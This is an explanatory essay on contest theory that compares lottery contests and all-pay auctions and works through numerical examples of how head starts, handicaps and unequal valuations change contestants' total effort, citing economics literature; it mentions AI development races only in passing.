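# Head starts and handicaps in contest design, and what they imply for AI races

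## Contests, effort and the two ways to favor a contestant

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies competitions in which everyone spends effort or money they can't recover and only the winner gets the prize. Firms lobby for one licence, researchers write proposals for one grant, and employees work late for one promotion. The people who run such competitions often favor somebody, as when a university adds points to some applicants' totals or a racing official makes the best horse carry extra weight. Economists have worked out how this favoritism changes contestants' effort, and much depends on its form. The same question arises for companies and states that race to build more capable AI, though many observers would like less effort in that race, not more.

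### What counts as a contest

*Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020), a survey of the field, defines contests as games in which players spend costly resources they cannot recover, and in which a player's chance of success rises with its own spending relative to everyone else's. An ordinary auction is not a contest in this sense, because the losing bidders keep their money. "Effort" means whatever the contestants use up, whether hours, cash or laboratory time.

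A contestant's expected payoff is then

chance of winning × valuation − effort.

The valuation is what the prize is worth to the contestant relative to its cost of effort. Folding the cost into the valuation may look like a sleight of hand, but the arithmetic is harmless. Suppose that the prize is worth 30 to each of two contestants, and that a unit of effort costs one of them 3 and the other 5. If *p* is the chance of winning and *x* the effort, the more efficient contestant wants to make 30*p* − 3*x* as large as possible. Dividing by 3 gives 10*p* − *x*, and the division cannot change which effort is best, any more than keeping accounts in euros instead of dollars would. For the less efficient contestant the same step gives 6*p* − *x*. So a contestant who works cheaply and a contestant who badly wants to win behave identically in the model, and a higher valuation simply means a stronger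 contestant. (The trick needs costs that grow in proportion to effort, and it counts effort in units of work, not in what each contestant pays for them.)

The contestant with the higher valuation is the favorite, and the other is the underdog. To predict what they do, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of plans where neither contestant could do better by changing only its own. Total effort is the sum of what all contestants are expected to spend in equilibrium.

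### Two rules for choosing the winner

A contest success function is the rule that turns efforts into chances of winning. Most of the theory uses one of two such functions.

In an all-pay auction, the contestant with the highest score always wins. A contestant who puts in 3 units of effort beats a rival who puts in 2, and so does one who puts in 2.01. In a lottery contest, each unit of effort is like a raffle ticket, so a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total score. A contestant who puts in 3 units against a rival's 2 wins 60% of the time.

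Both rules belong to a family named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each contestant's effort is raised to a power *r* before the shares are computed. With *r* = 1, the rule is the lottery contest. With *r* = 2, a contestant who spends 3 against a rival's 2 wins 9 times in 13, or about 69% of the time. As *r* grows without limit, the rule approaches the all-pay auction. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret *r* as a measure of how little luck affects the outcome. A five-day cricket match leaves less room for luck than one that lasts a couple of hours, so it is closer to an all-pay auction.

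### A favorite at 10 and an underdog at 6

Take a favorite who values the prize at 10 and an underdog who values it at 6, with no favoritism of any kind.

To solve the lottery contest, let *x*₁ be the favorite's effort, *x*₂ the underdog's and *X* their sum. Each additional unit of effort raises the favorite's chance of winning at the rate *x*₂/*X*², which is worth 10*x*₂/*X*² because the favorite values the prize at 10. The favorite adds effort until this gain falls to 1, the cost of a unit, so *x*₂ = *X*²/10. The same reasoning for the underdog, who values the prize at 6, gives *x*₁ = *X*²/6. Adding the two equations gives *X* = *X*²(1/10 + 1/6), so *X* = 60/16 = 3.75. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) gives a formula for any number of contestants, which for two reduces to the product of the valuations divided by their sum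 and yields the same result.

In the all-pay auction, no pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium. Suppose the underdog planned to spend exactly 2. The favorite would spend slightly more and win for sure. Foreseeing this, the underdog would either spend slightly more still or spend nothing. But if the underdog were certain to spend nothing, the favorite would cut its own effort almost to zero, which would tempt the underdog back in. In equilibrium, both must therefore be unpredictable. The favorite picks its effort at random, with every amount between 0 and 6 equally likely. The underdog spends nothing with probability (10 − 6)/10, or 40%, and otherwise picks the same way the favorite does.

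Neither contestant can gain by deviating. If the underdog spends *x*, for any *x* up to 6, it beats the favorite with probability *x*/6, so its payoff is 6 × *x*/6 − *x* = 0. If the favorite spends *x* in the same range, it wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × *x*/6, so its payoff is always 4. Spending more than 6 would only waste money. On average, the favorite spends 3 and the underdog spends 60% of 3, or 1.8, for a total of 4.8.

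| | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite's expected effort | 2.34 | 3.00 |
| Underdog's expected effort | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| Total effort | 3.75 | 4.80 |
| Favorite's chance of winning | 62.5% | 70% |
| Favorite's expected payoff | 3.91 | 4.00 |
| Underdog's expected payoff | 0.84 | 0 |

Both contestants would try harder against an equal. In the lottery contest, two contestants who each valued the prize at 10 would spend 2.5 apiece, and two who valued it at 6 would spend 1.5 apiece. When a contestant at 10 faces one at 6, the favorite spends 2.34 and the underdog 1.41. In the all-pay auction, average spending falls from 5 against an equal to 3 for the favorite, and from 3 to 1.8 for the underdog. The underdog spends less because effort is less likely to win against a strong rival, and the favorite spends less because a weak rival is less of a threat. This discouragement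 effect is so strong in the all-pay auction that two contestants at 6 would spend more in total than the unequal pair (6 against 4.8), even though one member of the unequal pair values the prize far more. In the lottery contest, the unequal pair spends more (3.75 against 3). *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) used unequal valuations to explain why so few groups lobby for politically allocated prizes, and why they spend so little compared with what the prizes are worth. Researchers dispute how far the effect carries over to other contests and whether equality always produces the most effort.

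### Adding to a score and weighting it

So far a contestant's score has simply been its effort. A contest designer, meaning whoever sets the rules and commits to them before the contestants choose their efforts, can break that link. The general form is

score = weight × effort + head start,

with a separate weight and a separate head start for each contestant. The winning rule then applies to scores instead of efforts: the highest score wins the all-pay auction, and shares of the total score set the odds in the lottery contest. The contestants still pay only for their effort.

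*Favoritism in Contests* (Kirkegaard 2008) gives a test for each instrument. A contestant in an all-pay auction has a head start if it would win when nobody made any effort. It has a handicap if an extra unit of its effort raises its score by less than an extra unit of its rival's effort raises the rival's. A head start is therefore a fixed amount added to a contestant's score whatever its effort, and a handicap is a weight that makes its effort count for less. The full set of weights is the contest's bias. Without head starts, only the ratio of the weights matters. Weights of 0.6 on the favorite and 1 on the underdog give the same rule as weights of 3 and 5, so handicapping one contestant is equivalent to favoring the other.

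An all-pay auction can favor the underdog with a head start of, say, 2, or with a handicap that gives the favorite's spending a weight of 0.6. If the underdog spends 3, the favorite needs 5 to tie under either rule. If the underdog spends nothing, the favorite needs 2 against the head start and nothing under the handicap. If the underdog spends 6, the favorite needs 8 against the head start and 10 under the handicap. A head start therefore matters most to a favorite who hoped to win by spending little, and a handicap to one whose rival spends heavily. Kirkegaard's summary, for contestants who do not know each other's valuations, is that a head start mainly affects whether they take part at all, and a handicap mainly affects the relative scores of those who do.

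Researchers disagree about whether head starts and handicaps are equivalent, but the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Chowdhury and colleagues use "handicap" for any measure that holds the favorite back and "head start" for any measure that directly helps the disadvantaged side. They hold that the two do not differ from a modeling point of view, since both arguably change incentives in the same way. Kirkegaard insists that giving a contestant a head start is not equivalent to handicapping its opponent. The numbers above support Kirkegaard, and Chowdhury and colleagues' own survey treats additive and multiplicative bias separately because they create different incentives.

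A more serious complaint about the lottery contest is that adding a constant to a contestant's tickets is convenient but arbitrary. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, reports the criticism that such formulas are ad hoc, and also notes that real prizes usually go to noisy signs of performance, so it is not obvious what adjusting effort itself means. Yu derives the formula from more basic requirements. The central one concerns how much each contestant's effort reduces a rival's chance of winning, compared with making no effort. The relative size of these reductions must stay the same when everyone's effort doubles or triples. Together with two standard conditions, this leads to scores made of a weight times a power of effort, plus a constant. The derivation improves on assuming the formula, but it shows only that the formula is coherent, and a particular admissions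 office or funding agency may still work differently.

### Favoritism in golf, admissions and research grants

According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the word "handicap" comes from hand in cap, a game played in 17th-century Britain in which a neutral umpire set the odds between two unequal bettors. By the middle of the 18th century the word was used in horse racing, where an umpire decided how much weight each horse should carry so that inferior horses had a chance. The extra load slows a horse at every stride, so it is roughly like a multiplicative weight. In golf, by contrast, a handicap is the number of strokes a player subtracts from the final score. Weaker players subtract more, so in contest theory a golf handicap is a head start.

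The best-known head start in the literature comes from admissions at the University of Michigan. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, from the 1998 academic year the university scored applicants to its main undergraduate college on an index of up to 150 points. Applicants earned points for grades, test scores, the essay and other factors, and members of underrepresented racial or ethnic minorities received 20 points automatically. Franke and colleagues cite the case as 20 points out of 150, which makes the bonus look smaller than it was, because 100 points were generally enough for admission. The bonus therefore supplied a fifth of the points an applicant typically needed. In June 2003 the Court struck the policy down six to three, holding that an automatic award to every such applicant was not narrowly tailored to the university's interest in a diverse student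 body.

Percentage rules are common in public procurement. Franke and colleagues mention California's highway auctions, where small firms get a 5 percent discount on their bids. (Strictly, these are not contests, since a losing firm does not pay its bid.)

Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council used both tools at once. Under the rules that Kirkegaard described in 2008, an applicant's record of past research made up 60% of the score for a standard grant and the proposed research 40%. Applicants within five years of their doctorate could have the weights reversed if that helped them. The record is fixed by the time an applicant writes the proposal, so a good record is a head start. But work on the proposal counts for 40% for the established scholar and up to 60% for the newcomer, which handicaps the established scholar. Suppose, with both parts marked out of 100, that the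 established scholar's record earns 90 and the newcomer's 50. The established scholar starts with 54 points and the newcomer, on the reversed weights, with 20. If the newcomer then writes a perfect proposal, the newcomer's total is 80, and the established scholar can match it with a proposal that earns 65. If the newcomer's proposal earns 60, the total is 56, and the established scholar can match it with a proposal that earns 5. It is hard to say which of the two the council meant to favor, but Kirkegaard argues that such an apparently self-contradictory design can be a good way to get better proposals.

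### What the designer wants

That argument assumes that the council wants its applicants to work hard, and the theory usually assumes that every designer wants to maximize total effort. This is reasonable for a funding agency if more work on a proposal tends to mean money better spent. But many organizers have other purposes. A recruiter wants to find the best candidate, and universities that favor some applicants seldom do it to make anyone study harder. Franke and colleagues accept this but argue that such policies should still be judged partly by their effect on effort. Some contests, such as wars, have no designer.

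A designer might instead want contestants to spend as little as possible. Chowdhury and colleagues give elections as an example, and the same applies to any competition whose effort is wasteful or dangerous. The equilibrium calculations don't change, but the designer now wants to lower the figures of 3.75 and 4.8. The discouragement effect, which is a nuisance to an organizer who wants effort, becomes useful.

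## Does a level playing field produce the most effort?

Contest designers rely on the claim that unequal contestants exert less effort than equal ones, whether they want to encourage effort or prevent it. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that this claim has no robust theoretical foundation, although much of the literature treats it as settled. They quote versions of it from surveys of both the theory and the experiments. Their objection concerns static contests, in which all contestants choose their effort once, at the same time.

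### The case for leveling

The argument for a level playing field follows from the discouragement effect. In an unequal contest, the underdog cuts back because its effort adds little to its chance of winning, and the favorite can then relax. If the designer removes the inequality, both reasons for holding back disappear and total effort rises.

A level playing field does produce the most effort in one kind of contest. Two contestants value the prize equally and pay the same for effort, but one is more able, so each unit of its effort earns more tickets in the lottery. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* explains that both choose the same effort. That effort is highest, at a quarter of the prize, when their abilities are equal, and it falls as the ratio of their abilities grows. With a prize worth 10, equally able contestants spend 2.5 each. If one is 5/3 times as able as the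 other, they spend 2.34 each, and if it is 10/3 times as able, they spend 1.78 each.

### How effort responds to a rival's effort

The first two steps depend on how a contestant responds to its rival. In the lottery contest, the best response of a contestant with valuation *v* to a rival who spends *y* is √(*vy*) − *y*. For the favorite, whose valuation is 10, this is 1.74 if the underdog spends 0.5, 2.5 if the underdog spends 2.5, 1.75 if the underdog spends 6, and nothing if the underdog spends 10 or more. The best response rises with the rival's spending until the two spend the same amount, then falls. The change is more abrupt in the all-pay auction, where the best response to a known effort is to spend slightly more until the rival's effort reaches the contestant's own valuation, and beyond that to spend nothing.

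In the lottery equilibrium, the favorite spends more than its rival, which puts it on the rising side of the hump, so if the underdog cuts back, the favorite does too. The underdog is on the falling side, so it spends more when the favorite cuts back. Suppose the underdog's valuation drops from 6 to 3. If the favorite kept its effort at 2.34, the underdog would cut its own from 1.41 to 0.31. But the favorite cuts its effort to 1.78, so the underdog settles at 0.53. In this contest, the favorite's cut partly reverses the underdog's, rather than encouraging the underdog to cut further, as the standard story can suggest.

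Some contests lack the hump altogether. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) show that in every Tullock contest, extra effort by the contestant who is already exerting more makes the other's effort less effective. This effect, which they call suppression, follows from the formula, whatever the competition is like. They then build a different contest success function that also allows empowerment, where the extra effort makes the other's effort more effective and the contestant exerting less responds by investing more. Either effect could arise in a patent race. With strong patent protection, research by the firm that invests more closes off the other's options. Where knowledge leaks out through imitation and staff who change jobs, the same research makes the other firm's work more productive.

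Sorokin and Matros give their two contestants equal costs when costs are known, so their model does not directly show how inequality affects total effort. It does show that the first step of the leveling argument is an assumption about the setting that needs checking. They also find that although suppression discourages a contestant who is outspent, evenly matched contestants work harder as it increases, up to a point, because a lead becomes more valuable.

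### Three ways to make contestants unequal

The argument's conclusion also depends on what "more unequal" means. Each entry below gives the favorite's expected effort, the underdog's, and the total.

| Valuations | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2.00 + 2.00 = 4.00 | 4.00 + 4.00 = 8.00 |
| 10 and 6 | 2.34 + 1.41 = 3.75 | 3.00 + 1.80 = 4.80 |
| 20 and 6 | 3.55 + 1.07 = 4.62 | 3.00 + 0.90 = 3.90 |
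| 10 and 3 | 1.78 + 0.53 = 2.31 | 1.50 + 0.45 = 1.95 |

Changing the valuations from 8 and 8 to 10 and 6 keeps their average the same but lowers total effort in both contests, by 6% in the lottery and 40% in the all-pay auction. The lottery still departs from the standard story, because the contestant whose valuation rises from 8 to 10 works harder than before. That contestant's stronger desire to win raises their effort by more than the weaker competition reduces it. Total effort falls only because the other contestant cuts back by more.

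Raising the favorite's value for the prize from 10 to 20 increases total effort in the lottery from 3.75 to 4.62 but reduces it in the all-pay auction from 4.8 to 3.9. In the lottery, more tickets always improve the odds, so a favorite who wants the prize twice as much buys a lot more of them. In the all-pay auction, the favorite never needs to bid more than 6, because the underdog won't go higher, so the favorite's expected effort stays at 3 however much more it wants the prize. Total effort falls because the underdog now stays out 70% of the time instead of 40%.

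Lowering the underdog's valuation from 6 to 3 reduces total effort to 2.31 in the lottery and 1.95 in the all-pay auction. These are exactly half the totals for valuations of 20 and 6. The ratio of the valuations is the same in both cases, so the odds are too, and the favorite wins 77% of the time in the lottery and 85% in the all-pay auction. The odds alone therefore don't determine how much effort a contest produces.

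*On Asymmetry in All-Pay Auctions* splits any change in valuations into a change in their sum and a change in their ratio. When the favorite's valuation rises from 10 to 20 and the underdog's stays at 6, the sum rises from 16 to 26. Had the ratio stayed at 10 to 6, the larger sum would have raised total effort from 3.75 to 6.09 in the lottery and from 4.8 to 7.8 in the all-pay auction. The wider ratio brings those totals down to 4.62 and 3.9. Inequality therefore reduces effort in both contests, but in the lottery the larger sum raises effort by more than the inequality reduces it.

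The effect of leveling the field also depends on which average is held fixed. If the valuations of 10 and 6 come, as before, from a prize worth 30 and unit costs of 3 and 5, a designer who equalized the costs at their average of 4 would give both contestants a valuation of 7.5. Total effort would rise from 4.8 to 7.5 in the all-pay contest but stay at 3.75 in the lottery.

It also matters whether the designer cares about the work contestants do or what they pay to do it. Suppose the favorite's unit cost falls from 3 to 1.5, which raises its valuation to 20. In the lottery, the amount of work rises from 3.75 to 4.62 units, while the combined cost to the contestants falls from 14.06 to 10.65. An agency that wants research proposals would welcome the change, and so would a critic of lobbying who worries about wasted money. (The contest with unequal abilities, where inequality always lowers effort,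 counts what the contestants pay. Counted in tickets, it is the ordinary lottery contest with unequal valuations.)

### Relative and absolute strength

Drugov and Ryvkin base a general objection on this ambiguity. They divide two-player static contests into two classes. In models with relative types, only strength relative to the rival matters, so two equally matched contestants spend the same whether both are strong or both are weak. The lottery with unequal abilities is an example. In models with absolute types, the level of strength matters too, as in the lottery with unequal valuations, where two contestants who each value the prize at 10 spend more than two who each value it at 6.

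Relative types allow a clean test of whether inequality lowers effort, because making both contestants stronger changes nothing. Drugov and Ryvkin count a pair as surely more unequal if the stronger contestant becomes stronger, the weaker becomes weaker, or both. Such a change always lowers total effort in some of their models and always raises it in others. When the contestants are nearly equal, their efforts generally move by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the contest with unequal abilities, both contestants instead cut back, as in the usual argument for a level playing field. Drugov and Ryvkin know of no other widely used model where this happens, apart from mathematically equivalent versions.

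Their leading counterexample is a contest in which effort raises a contestant's chance of winning at a constant rate, whatever the rival does, and the cost of effort grows with its square. Suppose each unit of the favorite's effort counts 1.2 times as much as it would among equals, and each unit of the underdog's counts 1/1.2 times as much. The favorite then exerts 20% more effort than an equal would and the underdog 17% less, so total effort rises by 1.7%. The underdog cuts back, as expected, but the favorite has no reason to relax, because the return on its effort doesn't depend on what the underdog does.

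This example has two problems. With the costs that Drugov and Ryvkin use, an underdog would prefer to spend nothing, if allowed, as soon as the contestants differed at all. Raising the cost of effort for both contestants fixes this without changing the percentages. The more serious problem is that 1.2 and 1/1.2 average slightly more than 1, so the contest has become more responsive to effort overall as well as less equal. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the favorite's increase and the underdog's cut would cancel exactly.

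For absolute types the objection is stronger. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that if total effort always rises (or always falls) with each contestant's strength, it depends only on some average of the two strengths, and that this average differs between contests. For the lottery it is the harmonic mean, 2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals. Valuations of 10 and 6 have a harmonic mean of 7.5, so two contestants at 7.5 spend as much in total as the unequal pair. Spreading the contestants apart lowers total effort if the average held fixed gives more weight to the stronger contestant than the harmonic mean does, as the ordinary average does, and raises it if that average gives more weight to the weaker. When the contest's own average belongs to the usual family of means, there is always one definition of greater inequality that lowers effort and another that raises it.

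How much this should worry a defender of leveling depends on whether the definitions are natural ones. In the lottery, inequality lowers effort if the average valuation is held fixed and makes no difference if the average cost is. Those are the two obvious choices, and it is hard to think of a reason to hold fixed an average that would make effort rise. But effort in another contest on Drugov and Ryvkin's list depends on the ordinary average. There, inequality makes no difference when that average is fixed and raises effort when the harmonic mean is fixed. Many real changes also hold no average fixed, as when a favorite buys better equipment and its rival's stays the same.

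### The curvature of costs

The exact cancellation with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 depends on costs that grow with the square of effort. Drugov and Ryvkin also solve a version in which costs grow with the cube of effort. The favorite's effort then rises by 9.5% and the underdog's falls by 10.6%, so the total drops slightly. If costs instead grew with effort to the power 1.5, the favorite's effort would rise by 44% and the underdog's would fall by 36%, raising the total by 4%. Steeper costs limit how much effort the favorite adds, so the total rises only when costs are gentle enough for the favorite to add more than the underdog cuts.

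Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, finds a similar result in a much more general setting. William Stein had earlier shown that variation in valuations lowers total effort in the lottery contest with linear costs, provided that nobody drops out. Ryvkin allows each additional unit of effort to cost more than the last, and spreads contestants' abilities slightly around a fixed average. To first order, the gains and losses in effort cancel. To second order, total effort increases with the variance of abilities if costs are not too steep, and decreases if they are steep enough. This holds whether or not contestants know each other's abilities. Because the method is an approximation around equality, it is unreliable for a gap as wide as 10 against 3. But it does answer the objection that inequality raises effort only when it also raises average ability.

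Skill can matter in a way that valuations do not capture. *Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) studies two contestants whose output depends on effort and on a skill that neither of them knows exactly. A little extra effort changes the result only when the two would otherwise have nearly tied, so the incentive to add effort depends on how often near-ties occur and how much effort raises output when they do.

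Suppose output is skill multiplied by effort, and each of two employees has a skill equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If they work equally hard, near-ties occur at an average skill of 0.5. If one is replaced by somebody whose skill is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, near-ties are just as frequent but occur at an average skill of 0.75, where an hour of work produces more. The return to effort therefore rises by half for both employees. If costs grow with the fourth power of effort, which is steep enough to keep the weaker employee from giving up, both work about 11% harder. Two employees of the stronger kind would have a still higher return to effort, so the example supports hiring able people more than it supports hiring unequal ones. Still, replacing a strong employee with a weaker one to make the pair evenly matched can make both work less.

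With at least three contestants, the way prizes are divided also affects who works harder. In models where strength means a higher valuation of the prize or a lower cost of effort, the stronger contestant normally works harder than the weaker one. In *Player strength and effort in contests*, Giebe and Gürtler (2024) argue that this result comes from how those models define strength. When they model strength as an addition to output instead, stronger contestants work harder if only the best performer wins a prize, but less hard if everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize. A strong contestant is unlikely to finish last, so in the second case it can ease off while weaker ones work to avoid last place.

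### The defenders' reply

Defenders of leveling can point first to the all-pay auction. When valuations are known, a stronger favorite or a weaker underdog always lowers total effort, whichever average is chosen. Drugov and Ryvkin's two classes exclude this auction because they cover contests in which each contestant settles on a definite effort. Private information can discourage contestants even more. In *Ex ante heterogeneity in all-pay many-player auctions with Pareto distribution of costs*, Parreiras and Rubinchik find that when an all-pay auction has many contestants, those whom rivals expect to have relatively high costs make no effort, even if their actual costs turn out to be low.

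Defenders of the claim that inequality lowers effort can also reply that no sensible person meant every kind of inequality. The survey of experiments that Drugov and Ryvkin quote includes the qualification "appropriately normalized depending on the contest". The reply is fair, and the claim does hold for the lottery contest when the average valuation stays fixed. But people who recommend leveling rarely mention the qualification, and Ryvkin shows that with convex costs the claim can fail even when the average is fixed. Drugov and Ryvkin concede that the models in which discouragement occurs may be the realistic ones, and that psychological factors outside the standard models could also produce it.

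The disagreement matters most when the designer has to choose between helping the underdog and restraining the favorite. Raising the prize's value to the underdog from 6 to 10 increases total effort in both contests. Lowering its value to the favorite from 10 to 6 increases total effort in the all-pay auction but reduces it in the lottery. A designer who can't change what the prize is worth to anyone can only adjust the scoring rule, and head starts and handicaps have their own effects. Because leveling doesn't always increase effort, the designer may have to give up some fairness to get more effort, or some effort to get more fairness.

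## Head starts: who should get them and how large

In an all-pay auction with two contestants, a designer who wants the most total effort should give the weaker contestant a head start, and its best size is simple to calculate. In a lottery contest, the same head start usually lowers total effort. These results assume that everyone knows how much each contestant values the prize, but *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2009) finds that a head start for the weaker contestant still raises total effort when valuations are private.

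### The effort curve in an all-pay auction

Suppose we add *d* points to the underdog's score, with the favorite again at 10 and the underdog at 6. The favorite now has no chance if it spends less than *d*. The underdog still won't spend more than 6, so its score never exceeds 6 + *d*, and the favorite never needs to spend more than that. If *d* is at most 4, then 6 + *d* is at most 10, so the favorite is willing to spend that much. In equilibrium it picks its effort at random between *d* and 6 + *d*, which is its old plan shifted up by *d*. As before, the underdog spends nothing 40% of the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 6.

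Neither contestant can do better by spending differently. If the favorite spends *x* in its new range, it wins with probability 0.4 + (*x* − *d*)/10. Its expected payoff is ten times that probability minus *x*, which equals 4 − *d* for every *x* in that range.

The underdog exerts as much effort with the head start as without it, because the favorite raises its own effort by exactly the size of the head start. Each unit of the underdog's effort therefore adds as much to its chance of winning as before, and its payoff is still zero. On average, the favorite's effort is 3 + *d* and the underdog's is 1.8, for a total of 4.8 + *d*. At *d* = 4, the total is 8.8.

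When *d* exceeds 4, the favorite no longer uses the whole range, because it won't spend more than 10. The underdog could win for certain by spending 10 − *d*, which would leave it a payoff of *d* − 4. In response, the favorite sometimes gives up, spending nothing with probability (*d* − 4)/6 and otherwise picking an amount between *d* and 10. The underdog spends nothing with probability *d*/10 and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 10 − *d*. Average effort is (100 − *d*²)/12 for the favorite and (10 − *d*)²/20 for the underdog, and both shrink as *d* grows.

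| Underdog's head start | Favorite's expected effort | Underdog's expected effort | Total effort | Favorite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 4.80 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.80 | 6.80 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 1.80 | 8.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 7.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 4.25 | 0.45 | 4.70 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

*Contests with endogenous discrimination* (Li and Yu, 2012) established the general rule that, with two contestants, the best head start for the underdog equals the difference between their valuations. Here that is 10 − 6 = 4.

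Without favoritism, the favorite wins 70% of the time, so the prize is worth an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 to the winner. The contestants put in effort worth 4.8, and the favorite keeps the other 4 as surplus. Giving the underdog a head start of up to 4 doesn't change the odds, so the prize's average value stays at 8.8, and each point turns one unit of the favorite's surplus into effort. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, describe the result as a transfer of the favorite's whole expected benefit to the designer. Beyond 4, more points can only create a surplus for the underdog. They also make the contestant who values the prize less win more often, which reduces the total value that can be turned into effort.

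The total of 8.8 is higher than the 8 that two contestants who each value the prize at 8 would spend, although the average valuation is the same. So in an all-pay auction, a designer who can award head starts has no reason to prefer an equal pair to this unequal one. The favorite's extra strength raises total spending if the designer can make the favorite use it.

A head start only has to be roughly the right size to do better than no favoritism, because total effort stays above 4.8 for any head start up to about 6.9. But too large a head start lowers effort more than too small a one. A head start of 3 gives 7.8 and one of 5 gives 7.5, so a designer who is unsure of the gap should lean slightly toward the smaller figure.

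### Choosing the favorite's rival

With more than two contestants, a head start for one can also shut others out. A contestant who values the prize at 6 will not compete against a head start of 7, since matching it would take more effort than the prize is worth. Franke and colleagues use this to let the designer pick any two contestants, exclude the rest, and apply Li and Yu's rule to the pair.

The two who compete should always be the favorite and either the second strongest contestant or the weakest. Suppose three contestants value the prize at 10, 6 and 3. If the contestant at 6 gets a head start of 4, the contestant at 3 stays out and total effort is 8.8 on average, as before. If the contestant at 3 gets a head start of 7, the contestant at 6 stays out. The favorite then spends between 7 and 10, or 8.5 on average. The weakest contestant spends nothing 70% of the time and between 0 and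 3 otherwise, which adds 0.45 on average and brings the total to 8.95.

A weaker rival exerts less effort but justifies a larger head start, which makes the favorite exert more. If the rival values the prize at *v*, total effort is 10 − *v*/2 + *v*²/20. This is lowest at *v* = 5, half the favorite's valuation, and rises in both directions. Under Franke and colleagues' general condition, the favorite should face the weakest contestant if the favorite's valuation exceeds the sum of the second-highest and lowest valuations, and the second-strongest contestant if it is below that sum. Here 10 exceeds 6 + 3, so the weakest rival is better.

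A real designer probably should not act on this. The gain over the more natural pairing is 0.15, or under 2%, and it depends on getting the head start exactly right. If the designer gives the contestant at 3 a head start of 8 instead of 7, total effort drops to 6.2. If the designer makes the same mistake with the contestant at 6, giving a head start of 5 instead of 4, total effort is still 7.5. A little extra help is enough to let a weak rival win with little effort, and the favorite gives up correspondingly fast.

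Franke and colleagues prove that when the highest of three valuations is less than the sum of the other two, and no two are equal, some set of head starts draws in all three contestants and produces more total effort than the best design with two. With valuations of 10, 8 and 6, the best design for the first two alone gives the contestant at 8 a head start of 2, and total effort is 9.2. Also giving the contestant at 6 a head start of 3 raises the total to 9.21. The favorite must now put in more than 3, rather than more than 2, to have any chance, and its average effort rises from 6 to 6.08. The contestant at 8 stays out a third of the time instead of a fifth, and its average effort falls from 3.2 to 3.11. The third contestant is almost always idle and adds 0.02 on average.

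This improvement is tiny, and adjusting the third contestant's head start always adds less than 0.03 in this kind of equilibrium. The result matters more to theorists, because it means nobody can find the best head starts for a larger field by looking only at pairs. Franke and colleagues leave the general problem open, since no one had yet worked out all the equilibria of an all-pay auction with head starts.

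They do show that head starts alone can never reach the ceiling. Total effort cannot exceed 10 in any of these examples, because no contestant will spend more on average than its chance of winning times its valuation. To reach 10, the favorite would have to spend exactly 10 and win every time. Against a single rival at 6, a head start above 4 would tempt the rival to outbid even that. With a head start of 4 or less the rival would stay idle, but then the favorite could win by spending just over 4 and would have no reason to spend 10. (A designer who can also weight the contestants' efforts can get closer.)

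### Why free tickets fail in a lottery

In the lottery contest, a head start is a bundle of free tickets, and the underdog responds as one might have feared it would in the all-pay auction, by buying that many fewer. Without favoritism, the favorite buys 2.34 tickets and the underdog buys 1.41. When the favorite holds 2.34 tickets, the underdog wants to hold 1.41 whether it bought them or got them free, because the value of one more ticket is the same either way. So if the designer gives the underdog 1 ticket, it buys only 0.41. The favorite still faces 1.41 tickets and has no reason to change its effort, so total effort falls from 3.75 to 2.75.

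In both contests, giving the underdog a head start leaves its odds of winning unchanged. In the all-pay auction the favorite offsets the head start by spending more, while in the lottery the underdog offsets it by spending less.

Once the head start passes 1.41, the underdog stops buying tickets, and additional free tickets now give the favorite stiffer competition. The favorite responds to them as it would to tickets the underdog had bought, so it buys the most, 2.5, when the head start is also 2.5. A head start this large therefore produces total purchases of at most 2.5, a third less than with no head start.

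Giving a head start to a contestant who stays out of the contest doesn't help much either. Suppose a third contestant values the prize at 3. Without favoritism it buys no tickets in the lottery, because the competition between the other two is too strong. If the designer gives it 1 ticket, it still buys none, but the free ticket counts in the draw. The favorite responds by buying slightly more (2.48) and the underdog by buying less (1.09), so total effort falls to 3.57. Franke and colleagues prove that, for any number of contestants, if at least two still make an effort under some set of head starts, the designer would get more effort by removing the head starts.

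The exception is a favorite so far ahead that its rivals hardly matter. If the underdog values the prize at 3 instead of 6, total effort without favoritism is 2.31, of which the underdog supplies only 0.53. Giving the underdog a head start of 2.5 leads it to spend nothing, but the favorite then spends 2.5, so total effort rises by 8%. That is a quarter of the favorite's valuation, the same as it would spend against an equal and the most that any head start can induce when only one contestant is active.

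Even here, a designer who gives too small a head start could do harm. A head start of 0.53 replaces the underdog's own effort, and the total drops to 1.78. Only head starts between about 1.3 and 4.1 do better than no head start.

With two contestants, the exception applies when the favorite's valuation is more than three times the underdog's. With more contestants the threshold can be higher, because the others add competition of their own. Four times the second-highest valuation is always enough, because total effort in an unbiased lottery never exceeds the second-highest valuation, which is then at most a quarter of the favorite's. The designer can split the 2.5 tickets among the favorite's rivals in any way, since the favorite cares only about the total. None of the rivals makes any effort, so this hardly opens up the competition, though someone who saw only the scores might think it did.

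### Head starts that no designer chose

Some head starts exist without anyone designing them. *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights* (Konrad, 2002) studies incumbents who have to defend what they hold, such as a dictator with rivals for power or a manager whose job others want. The incumbent wins unless the rival outspends it by more than a fixed amount. A dictator might have this advantage because of religious standing or because defending is easier than attacking.

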